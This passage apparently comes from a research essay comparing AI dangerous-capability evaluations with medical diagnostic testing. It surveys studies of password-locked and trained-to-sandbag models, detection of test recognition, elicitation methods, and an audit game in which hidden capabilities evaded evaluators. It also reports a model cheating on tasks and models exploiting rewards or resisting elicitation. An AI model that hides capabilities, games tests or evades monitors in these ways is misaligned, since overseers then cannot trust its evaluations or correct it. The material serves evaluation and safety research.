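Bova and colleagues compare a strong testing programme with a weak one. They measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10, set the danger threshold at 5, and let danger rise by one unit per period. Rates of 2 for the strong programme and 0.5 for the weak one reproduce the results they report. If testing is equally good at every level of danger, the weak programme has a probability of exp(−0.5 × 5) = 8% of missing the crossing altogether, and its average lag is about 1.5 periods, compared with 0.5 for the strong programme.

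Now suppose the testers lack the resources to build tests for the worst dangers, so that the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 in both programmes. By the time danger reaches 10, the total amount of testing above the threshold is 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 in the strong programme and 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 in the weak one. The probabilities of a miss are exp(−2.4) = 9% and exp(−0.9) = 41%, which match the paper's "around 0.1" and 0.4. The chance of having detected the crossing develops as follows:

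| True level of danger | Strong programme | Weak programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 6 | 86% | 39% |
| 8 | 89% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 59% |

The strong programme makes nearly all its detections between levels 5 and 6. If it hasn't detected the crossing by level 6, it probably won't for a long time. The estimates also stop keeping up with the system's actual level. When a system reaches level 10, they average about 6.4 in the strong programme and 5.4 in the weak one.

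The weak programme's average lag falls from about 1.5 periods to 1.27 when testing gets worse, because the average includes only the crossings that testers eventually detect. A developer who tracked only the lag would think the cuts had helped. Coronavirus studies that left out patients who never tested positive had a similar flaw.

If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops, even the strong programme is of little use. With a threshold of 8, the probability of a miss is exp(−0.1 × 2) = 82% in both programmes, consistent with the more than 80% that Bova and colleagues report. Good tests at lower levels can't compensate, because they detect only those levels.

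If testing concentrates on severe dangers, with a rate of 0.1 below level 6 and a high rate above it, testers will probably detect the crossing eventually, but about one period later than with even testing. They also get almost no warning, because a system at level 5 receives an average estimate of only 1.1. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. But they expect competition to lead developers to fund tests early on and then cut back to release sooner, so the estimates would be good for a while and then abruptly fall behind.

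### What the equations leave out

Measuring danger on a single scale is a strong simplification. Bova and colleagues note that the greatest risks may come from combinations of capabilities, such as long-term planning together with deception, and a system could be moderate on each scale and still dangerous overall. They also exclude false positives, so adding tests never does harm in their model, although it can in medicine.

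Test results also persist, so a test that misses a danger in one system keeps missing it in later ones, and only new tests or newly reached levels of danger add information. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because later training often makes an existing skill easier to use, and an old test could then detect in the next version what it missed in the last.

The derivation treats misses at different levels as independent, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system refuses or hides its ability on every test. The strong programme's probability of a miss is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 9% = 27%. Doubling the rate at every level would lower this only to about 21%, and no number of similar tests could lower it below 20%.

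Bova and colleagues looked at whether they could apply the model to real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another independent testing group, and concluded that the rates are too hard to infer from published results for now. The equations are therefore useful for comparing ways of spending a testing budget, but of little use for estimating how often real evaluations miss a capability.

### Three points at which a capability can be lost

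In this mathematical model, an early checkpoint has a lower true capability level, while refusals lower the detection rate. Scoring can also be wrong even after the AI model has demonstrated the capability. The split below separates these effects, using invented numbers for illustration. It is not an established method.

Take all the models whose released version has some hazardous capability. Suppose that the version the testers examined already has it in 80% of cases. Of those versions, 70% show it during the test, and the testers count what they see as a positive result in 90% of the cases where it appears. The overall sensitivity is

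0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50.

Multiplying the shares is valid even if the factors are related, because each share refers only to the cases left from the step before. Perfect elicitation would raise sensitivity only to 72%, because a fifth of the tested versions don't yet have the capability.

Changes in timing affect the factors differently:

| Change | Present in the tested version | Shown if present | Counted if shown |
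|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an early checkpoint instead of the release candidate | Falls, because later training adds skills | Often falls, because the model may not attempt the task | Little change |
| Testing after safety training instead of before | Little change | Falls, because the model refuses | Little change |
| Using a helpful-only version split off early | Falls | Rises | Little change |
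| Allowing more weeks for testing | Little change | Rises with better prompts and scaffolds | Rises if testers read more transcripts |
| Not retesting when users get better tools | Falls, if the tools count as part of the model | Falls, if they count as elicitation | Little change |

The last row depends on what counts as having a capability. If a new scaffold lets a model do something that no reasonable prompt could get from the bare model, testers can say either that the tested version lacked the capability or that they failed to elicit it. The loss is the same either way, but testers should agree on a definition before they compare figures.

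Combining a model's refusal rate and the severity of its answers into one score can hide a dangerous capability that the model has but rarely shows. The framework *FUSE* (2026) therefore reports how often a model refuses harmful requests separately from how severe its answers are when it complies. Suppose one model refuses 95% of requests and gives answers with a severity of 8 points to the rest, while another refuses 20% and gives answers with a severity of 0.5 points. Both average 0.4 points per request, but removing the refusals would make the first model much more dangerous and leave the second nearly harmless.

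METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. According to R&D World, its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its standard rule, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. A cheating attempt scored as a failure is a false negative only if the model could also have done the task honestly, and the attempt alone doesn't show whether it could.

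Even when a tester finds a capability, the result may not reach the public. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an audit model that also multiplies three quantities, one of which is the probability that an auditor reports a fault after finding it. The assumed values are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 for increasingly independent auditors. With the lowest value, the 50% in the illustration would become 30%. METR states that its post about Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team because METR had received sensitive information. This shows that a developer can influence what is published, though not that OpenAI suppressed anything.

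### How well the medical concepts fit

Severity of disease corresponds fairly well to strength of capability. In the equations of Bova and colleagues, with a constant rate of 0.5, testers detect a system one unit above the threshold with a probability of 39% and a system four units above it with a probability of 86%. If 80% of the dangerous systems in a sample are four units above the threshold and the rest are one unit above it, sensitivity is 77%. If the proportions are reversed, sensitivity falls to 49%. This is a spectrum effect like the one in medicine, and it follows from the equations without further assumptions. An evaluation that works on models already known to be dangerous may therefore do much worse on borderline models, which developers most need to know about.

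The comparison with disease weakens for very capable models. A more advanced disease usually leaves more signs, but a more capable AI model may be better at hiding what it can do. Bova and colleagues expect that detection could get easier and then harder again as capabilities grow. Testers may miss a partly developed skill because it appears only in settings that suit it. Once the skill becomes general, it appears nearly everywhere, unless the model can also underperform on purpose.

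Time since infection corresponds to the stage of training. A capability can be present after pretraining but hard to detect until instruction tuning makes it usable, and safety training can then hide it again. Its detection window therefore opens and closes, as for coronavirus, whereas an HIV infection stays detectable. However, the developer's choices, rather than elapsed time, determine when the window opens and closes. Developers can also go back and test a saved checkpoint, much as a lab can test a frozen blood sample. Fine-tuning by testers or attackers can reopen the window at any time.

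The formula for screening intervals applies less well to capability evaluations. It assumes that tumours appear independently of the screening schedule, but developers often arrange tests around the same training stages that add capabilities. If the last stage of reinforcement learning adds a skill and the final test comes before that stage, the test will miss the skill every time.

Some other features of AI evaluation have no good medical counterpart.

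**There is no independent reference standard.** A cervical smear can be checked against a biopsy, which fails for different reasons. A standard test of an AI model can be checked against stronger elicitation, but the two often share weaknesses, which makes the standard test look more sensitive than it is. Suppose ten models have a capability. Stronger elicitation finds it in seven, and the standard test finds it in five of those seven and none of the other three. The standard test appears to have a sensitivity of 5/7 = 71%, but its true sensitivity is 5/10 = 50%.

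Fine-tuning a model on virology to test its abilities can teach it virology. Testers can leave the original unchanged by fine-tuning a copy, but a positive result then applies to the copy. To tell whether training revealed a capability or created it, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring how much the model had to learn. For each training example, take the model's prediction error before training on that example and subtract the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length.

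Suppose the training examples are yes-or-no questions and the model starts out guessing, which gives an error of one bit per question. If it answers perfectly after three examples, the total error is 3 bits, and the training probably brought out a skill the model already had. If the error falls steadily to zero over 1,000 examples, the total is about 500 bits, and the model probably learned the skill during training. The measure doesn't separate these cases cleanly, because a model also absorbs some information from learning the answer format. Still, *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can bring out a large part of a model's best performance when the capability is already there. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and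 fine-tuned models.

**There are few models to study.** The cervical smear study included 1,781 women. If researchers had ten models known to have a capability and a test detected it in seven, the 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity would run from 35% to 93%. Even this interval would be too narrow if several of the models came from the same developer and shared training data, since they would tend to fail in the same way.

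**The model may recognise the test.** Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family of closed models scored highest. This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The scores also depend on elicitation, since using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered them by up to 0.08.

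Recognising a test affects a model's behaviour in at least some settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour. That work concerned willingness to misbehave, not ability. Recognising a test can also raise a capability score, for instance if the model looks up the benchmark's answer key.

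### The value of a clean result

A negative result multiplies the odds that a capability is present by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. With the illustrative sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, this factor is 0.53. If 20 models in 100 have the capability, a negative result lowers the probability that a given model has it from 20% to about 12%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does a similar calculation for tests made of many prompts. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% of prompts or an acceptable 0.5%. If a benchmark of 520 prompts finds no harmful output, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, so it is hardly any evidence against the higher rate. Dividing the odds by *D* takes roughly ln(*D*) / (*p*(1 − *r*)) prompts, where *p*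 is the higher rate and *r* is the acceptable rate as a fraction of it. Kaur compares current practice with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. The response in medicine was to calculate how large a trial must be to support a given claim.

These rates depend on the elicitation as well as on the model. Kaur describes a red-teaming campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds of danger by 9. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both, a failure would leave the odds unchanged. Better elicitation therefore usually helps more than adding prompts, as long as it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones.

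*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats absence as a claim to test statistically. Evaluators set a threshold, such as success on 1% of attempts, and test whether the model's true success rate is lower. If the model never succeeds, 299 independent attempts are enough at the usual 5% error level, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Deciding after each attempt whether to continue can reduce the average number of attempts by up to 40% when the capability is absent.

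Both calculations require roughly independent attempts. If the model recognises the evaluation and follows one policy throughout, 299 failures may provide little more evidence than one. The statistics also apply only to the elicitation that the testers used. Even if a model rarely succeeds with a given prompt and scaffold, a better scaffold might raise its success rate a hundredfold.

### Whether elicitation can bound risk

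Barnett and Thiergart claim that a score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, and they extend this claim to tasks that testers break into parts. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skill from material in its prompt, so low scores on the parts don't rule out success on the whole task.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) represents an AI model and its evaluator by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws can ignore its finer ones and behave exactly like a weaker model, and no evaluator that sees only behaviour can detect a perfect imitation. Prompting the model harder doesn't help as long as the imitation holds, although a sharper evaluator can catch imperfect ones. The theorem assumes that the model has information about which distinctions the evaluator draws and can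 carry out the imitation, which may be very difficult. It also treats a fine-tuned model as a different model, so it doesn't rule out breaking the imitation through training.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) deals with hidden behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. If one input in 10,000 triggers it, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of including such an input. In the worst case, choosing each new test based on earlier results doesn't help. Behaviour triggered by a password is close to this worst case, because a near miss gives the tester no hint. Most real capabilities probably aren't this hard to find, since a model that can write one exploit will usually show some related skill.

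The main reply is that preventing misuse only requires a bound on what attackers could get a model to do, not on everything it could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, provided that testers are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. Testers can have access that attackers lack, such as to a helpful-only version of the model, fine-tuning and the model's private reasoning.

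*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, describes human-bounding elicitation, in which the developer replaces the attackers with a red team that is at least as capable and observes what the team achieves. Redwood Research argues that a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model. This argument seems right for lone-wolf attackers, where the comparison is mostly one of labour and skill.

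The argument is weaker against states, because they may have more experts than the red team and their abilities are partly secret. Barnett and Thiergart also stress that the argument depends on keeping the weights secure, because a thief would have the same access as the testers. Developers do not always show that their testing is strong enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this criterion because the developer had promised intensive elicitation but had not justified why its methods would match those of potential attackers.

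Any bound also goes out of date as scaffolds and training methods improve. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the tests with the new methods and restrict access if the results get worse. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, whatever later tests show. Its red team would have to match any method the research community may invent later, which Redwood Research considers probably impossible. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers of open models do this testing before release, and that all developers publish their elicitation conditions along with the results. It also treats the uncertainty as the best argument for restricting access to a model.

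If the worry is that the model itself will act dangerously, the developer needs to do more than outdo human attackers at eliciting its capabilities. Redwood Research uses the term generalization-bounding elicitation for attempts to bound what a model might do when something in deployment unlocks behaviour that did not appear in tests. For this, the developer needs a stand-in for the model, usually a version trained to perform as well as it can.

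One argument for trusting a helpful-only model is that training removes habits that appear often. For instance, a general aversion to harmful tasks will show up during helpful-only training, so the developer can train it away. But a model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tasks might never sandbag during that training. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself should help, but good examples are scarce. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and collusion is one of the five test tasks, the training never addresses the sandbagging.

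Even training on the right task can fail to elicit a capability. The training examples may be worse than what the model could do unaided, as Greenblatt and colleagues also warn for models that surpass their human demonstrators. With reinforcement learning, the model could avoid trying its best strategies, so the reward never strengthens them. Redwood Research thinks humans could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try. That works only if they can think of the strategy, and a model's best strategy may not resemble a human one.

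A developer could instead argue that the model isn't sandbagging. When Redwood Research published its post, it thought models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, partly because they could barely reason about this kind of deception. The results of Li and colleagues make this argument harder to rely on for newer models, since sandbagging depends largely on recognising a test. The developer could also point to the model's scores. If the model isn't sandbagging, they should follow the trend of earlier models and be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones. This pattern may be difficult to fake, but for many capabilities nobody knows what the normal pattern is.

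Redwood Research considers how well elicitation works to be ultimately an empirical question. It recommends testing elicitation methods on models deliberately trained to underperform, but notes that a model that learned to sandbag by itself might respond differently.

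## Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities

When researchers train a model to hide a skill, they know the skill is there. This gives them a reference standard that ordinary evaluations lack, so they can measure how much of the skill each elicitation method brings out.

Greenblatt and colleagues planted capabilities in models for two reasons. Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which prompting failed to bring out something a model could do. And when fine-tuning seems to reveal a skill in an ordinary model, it may have taught the model that skill.

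### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs well only when a password is in the prompt. To make one, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, and a much weaker model's answers to the same kind of problem when it didn't. They then tried to restore the model's full performance without using the password.

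Studies of this kind usually report the share of the gap that a method recovers:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it and 65% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden percentage points, a recovery of 75%. Sensitivity differs from recovery because it also depends on a cut-off. The evaluation detects this capability if the cut-off is 60% but misses it if the cut-off is 70%.

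Greenblatt and colleagues used five tasks: writing code, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, explaining the bug in a program, and a toy task with chains of simple functions. For all but the toy task, they locked models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024.

When the task called for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than 4. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. On the explanations of faulty code, fine-tuning never reached the score the model got with the password, probably because reinforcement learning had made the strong model better than the reference explanations.

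The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

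Training on one subject often unlocked others. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in every branch. Training on one subject usually unlocked others even when each had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. One interpretation is that the models represent "give the right answer" more strongly than "give the right answer in biology". But examples from a subject that had not been part of the locking did little to restore performance.

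### Reinforcement learning without examples

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models when they had no good examples but did have a program that could check answers. One of their methods was expert iteration, which they ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the locked model wrote 640 answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64.

The method depends on how often the locked model solves problems on its own. If it solves 20% of them, it produces 128 correct answers per round, so all 64 that the researchers keep are correct. If it solves 1%, only about six of the 64 are correct. If it solves none, there are no correct answers for the reward to reinforce.

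Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on writing code and explaining mistakes, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the imitated model was very poor, and failed when the locked model produced random text. Starting with some medium-quality examples often gave good results in fewer steps.

Reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable for the capabilities that a model hides most completely. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that real models might explore even less than their locked models, because those had at least learned to make a poor attempt.

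An experiment on the toy task tested whether it matters when a model learns to hide a skill. Some very small models (18 million parameters) were locked during their original training, and others by fine-tuning afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still a small number. Models fine-tuned on more locking data were also harder to unlock. Most later experiments add the lock by fine-tuning at the end, so they probably test one of the easier cases to unlock.

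### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, but not its weights. The study used password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which had received extra training to make the lock harder to undo.

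*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) gives the fullest later account of Hofstätter and colleagues' results. It reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both elicit hidden capabilities, while activation steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on the code-writing task, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it. An outside evaluator who could only prompt the model would have missed the hidden coding ability.

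Le and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which they locked on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap in each model, with no obvious difference by size.

Le and colleagues also found that a different form of steering can work. Steering usually pushes the model's internal activity some distance in a chosen direction. They instead set the activity along that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly, a method they call reference-grafting. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in the same eleven models without changing any weights.

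Their explanation is that the lock has a threshold. In one small model, they gradually moved the internal value from its locked level to its honest level. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 60% of the way along and then levelled off. A tester who moved the value only halfway would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill. If other elicitation methods behave the same way, a lack of progress after moderate effort is weak evidence that more effort would also fail.

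Grafting needs a few examples of the model answering honestly. These are easy to get from a password-locked model with the password, but real evaluators wouldn't have the password. When Le and colleagues derived the honest value without it, recovery fell to about 28%. A direction they found in models told to underperform recovered almost nothing in models trained to underperform.

### Why fine-tuning results disagree

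Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, had much less success with fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, they instructed models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer badly, then tried to recover their performance with a few correct examples. Results differed widely between runs. On a science test, full fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's average score from about 18% to 77%, plus or minus 32 points over five runs. A lighter form of fine-tuning raised Llama-3.3-70B from about 7% to 80%, plus or minus 25 points. An evaluator who trained such a model only once could easily get a poor result.

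Niyigaba and colleagues also used the two kinds of planted model from *The Elicitation Game*, each made from a base version and an instruction-tuned version of a Mistral model. The table shows accuracy after elicitation:

| Model | Five worked examples in the prompt | Starting the answer for the model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 58% | 57% | 28% |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51% | 50% | 18% |
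| Circuit-broken, base | 27% | 61% | 58% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28% | 25% | 29% |

Measured against the 25% that guessing gives on four-option questions, fine-tuning recovered little or nothing from the password-locked models, while two low-effort prompting methods did much better. Fine-tuning worked well on the circuit-broken base model, whose capabilities should have been harder to recover. Le and colleagues found nearly the opposite with models they built. Fine-tuning recovered over 90% of the gap in their password-locked models and at most 19% in their circuit-broken one.

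The number and subject of the training examples may explain part of this. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that multiple-choice tasks need hundreds of examples, but Niyigaba and colleagues used only a few, taken from MMLU, whereas *The Elicitation Game* used questions about hazardous knowledge. Niyigaba and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which disables or adjusts selected parts of the network and did better than fine-tuning on three of the four models. They say they tuned every method on the same set of questions, but researchers often get worse results from competing methods than those methods can produce.

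The disagreement means that evaluators who fine-tune a model need to report the number of examples, their subject and the number of runs, because the result depends on all three. They also cannot skip prompting on the assumption that fine-tuning is stronger.

Scoring can also make elicitation look more successful than it was. Le and colleagues applied grafting to a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. It seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only which answer letter the model favoured, but much of the model's text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they required a coherent answer. A user who wanted instructions from this model would have got far less than the multiple-choice score suggested.

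### The sandbagging audit

The researchers in the studies above knew which models were hiding capabilities, but evaluators usually don't know this about a new model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could identify such models. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

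A red team prepared five models for the final game, two password-locked and three benign. A blue team that didn't know which was which had to say how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tasks. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points. The blue team first had 160 person-hours in which it couldn't train the models, then another 80 in which it could.

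| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's credence without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training them and two with training. Guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. The game showed that a determined red team can defeat detection methods that don't involve training.

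The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, a sensitivity of 50%. In the second phase, it caught Cedar but missed Oak. Specificity rose from zero to one in three, as the team correctly cleared none of the three other models in the first phase and one in the second. These samples are tiny, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its credences because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger. But the team missed Oak mostly because it lacked the time to train any model on the hacking challenges, where Oak's ability was hidden.

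Training on the task itself worked very well. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, fine-tuned the suspect model on it many times over, and kept the version with the best score. Training on one example raised Cedar's performance above its level with the password. After the game, the researchers used the same method on Oak, and its score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 points.

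The password raised Oak's score on those challenges by only 13 points, so the fine-tuned model did much better than Oak with the password, which was supposed to show the full hidden ability. Either the example taught Oak something, or the password had never brought out everything Oak could do. The score with the password is therefore only a lower bound on the true ability, even in a planted model.

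Training on other tasks gave mixed results. Training Cedar on one example from a graduate-level science test raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points and its score at tic-tac-toe by 41. For Oak, training on other tasks had almost no effect on the hacking challenges. This agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training seems to carry over between tasks on which a model is hiding its ability, but not from tasks on which it is already doing its best. Redwood Research's hypothetical model that sandbags only on collusion would be like Oak. An evaluator who has good examples only for harmless tasks could therefore miss a dangerous skill that a model hides selectively.

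The blue team also trained the models not to refuse harmful requests. This didn't raise the performance of either sandbagger, and scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had found that such training could bring out deliberately hidden capabilities, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the evaluation. If the newer result holds more widely, using a helpful-only model avoids open refusals, but the model may still underperform without anyone noticing.

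### Gains in benign models

Fine-tuning on one example also raised the scores of some models that weren't hiding anything. Baobab gained 10 points on the graduate-level science test, so the blue team continued to suspect it. A small reference model that the team knew was benign gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Most models' tic-tac-toe scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Keeping the best of many trained versions probably also raised scores by a few points through luck.

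Whether these gains are false positives depends on the purpose of the test. They were false positives for the blue team, which wanted to know whether a model was sandbagging. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure what a model can do, whatever the reason for its low score. If Baobab's gain reflects a real ability in science, the original test under-elicited the model, and the higher score is the better estimate. The tic-tac-toe result is misleading for both purposes, because a model that copies one sequence of moves hasn't become good at the game.

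Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train models on examples of the evaluation task whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is practical only if good examples exist, and there may be none for open-ended research tasks. A reasoning model might also lose its own way of reasoning if testers train it on another model's answers.

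### Training with weak supervision

As models become more capable, testers will increasingly be unable to write perfect examples or reliably grade the answers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studied this problem on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, using models trained to sandbag. Fine-tuning on examples from a weaker supervisor, followed by reinforcement learning, reliably restored the models' performance.

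Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning was reliable alone, according to the abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning almost always led the models to exploit the reward instead of doing better work. Fine-tuning alone was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Combining the two worked only if the model couldn't distinguish training from deployment. If it could, it might perform well in training and then sandbag again in deployment.

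Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models that successfully resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. A flat learning curve would not show that such a model lacked the capability, so evaluators would need another method.

There is little evidence on reasoning models. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports that several training methods restored the performance of models that had been instructed to sandbag. But the training worked by making the models worse at following instructions, including the instruction to sandbag, rather than by making them averse to sandbagging. The researchers would have preferred to use models trained to sandbag, but had trouble making any that kept sandbagging under even weak elicitation methods.

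### Whether the results carry over to real models

To plant a hidden capability, researchers choose a skill that the model clearly has and a rule for hiding it. Planted capabilities therefore resemble the clear-cut cases in a two-gate diagnostic study, which uses patients already known to be ill. Methods that work on planted capabilities may work less well on a capability that is weak, half-formed or hidden by the model's own reasoning, so applying the measured sensitivity to such capabilities would be spectrum bias.

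The results of Le and colleagues already contain a large spectrum effect. They applied the same method, reference-grafting, to several kinds of planted model:

| Planted model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Password-locked, multiple-choice questions (eleven models) | 94% to 101% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to fail multiple-choice tests (three models) | 95% to 101% |
| Password-locked, writing code (three models specialised in code) | 92% to 105% |
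| Password-locked, writing code (one general model) | 39% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to underperform in free text | Recovered in one run of four |
| Circuit-broken | −11% |

The method looks almost perfect in the first three rows of Le and colleagues' results, but less so in the lower rows. They acknowledge that it is unknown which rows real sandbagging would resemble.

The planted skills are also strong. In the eleven password-locked models, the password raised accuracy by 77 to 98 percentage points, so the hidden ability was close to perfect. Greenblatt and colleagues kept only coding problems that GPT-4 could solve and trained their strong models specifically for each task, which they acknowledge may make the hidden skill more "salient" than it would be in a real model. None of these studies hid an ability to complete a dangerous task only once in 50 attempts, though evaluators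 have to judge such borderline cases when a model is approaching a capability threshold. Le and colleagues found that where the accuracy gap was smaller, at 30 to 50 points, their recovery figures stayed noisy however many runs they did.

A finding from medicine allows a rough estimate of how much lower sensitivity might be in realistic cases. Lijmer and colleagues found that studies with separate control groups inflated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. If an elicitation method finds 95% of planted capabilities with a specificity of 90%, its ratio is 19 × 9 = 171. Dividing by three gives 57, which at the same specificity means a sensitivity of 86%, so the share of missed capabilities would rise from 5% to 14%. The medical factor may not apply to AI models at all, and the table above suggests that the differences could be far larger.

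Small samples add to the uncertainty. Even if we count all eleven of Le and colleagues' fine-tuned models as detections, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 72% to 100%. Those models are also not independent cases, because they come from only three families and have the same kind of lock. For the two sandbagging models in the final audit game, both of which stopped underperforming after training on the task, the interval is 16% to 100%.

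Researchers who use planted models acknowledge most of these limitations. Greenblatt and colleagues write that their models can follow a simple fixed rule, whereas a real model might hide a capability for other reasons and in ways that depend on the context. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of their own goals, since those models might adapt to the elicitation. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports similar reservations about the work on weak supervision, which used short, single-step tasks and planted sandbagging that may be more superficial than deception a model learned by itself.

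But planted models may also be unrealistically hard to detect, according to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the audit study. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A real model would probably have to work out when and how to sandbag, and a monitor that reads its reasoning might notice. Taylor and colleagues chose the harder setting because future systems may be able to sandbag without writing out any reasoning, but they say it is probably too pessimistic for current systems.

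The bias in these experiments therefore probably depends on what they test. Planted models are likely to be too easy a test of elicitation by training, so the high recovery figures are closer to a best case than an average. They may be too hard a test of detection without training, so the blue team's poor result doesn't show that evaluators would do equally badly with a model that began to sandbag by itself.

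Like two-gate studies in medicine, these experiments are most useful for ruling methods out. Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' password-locked models, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on it to find hidden skills. A method that passes needs a harder test. Researchers could plant weaker skills, much as the 1985 police study gave some volunteers lower doses of each drug, and could lock more models from the start of training. They would then know how quickly sensitivity falls as cases become less clear-cut.

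## The same model tested before and after stronger elicitation

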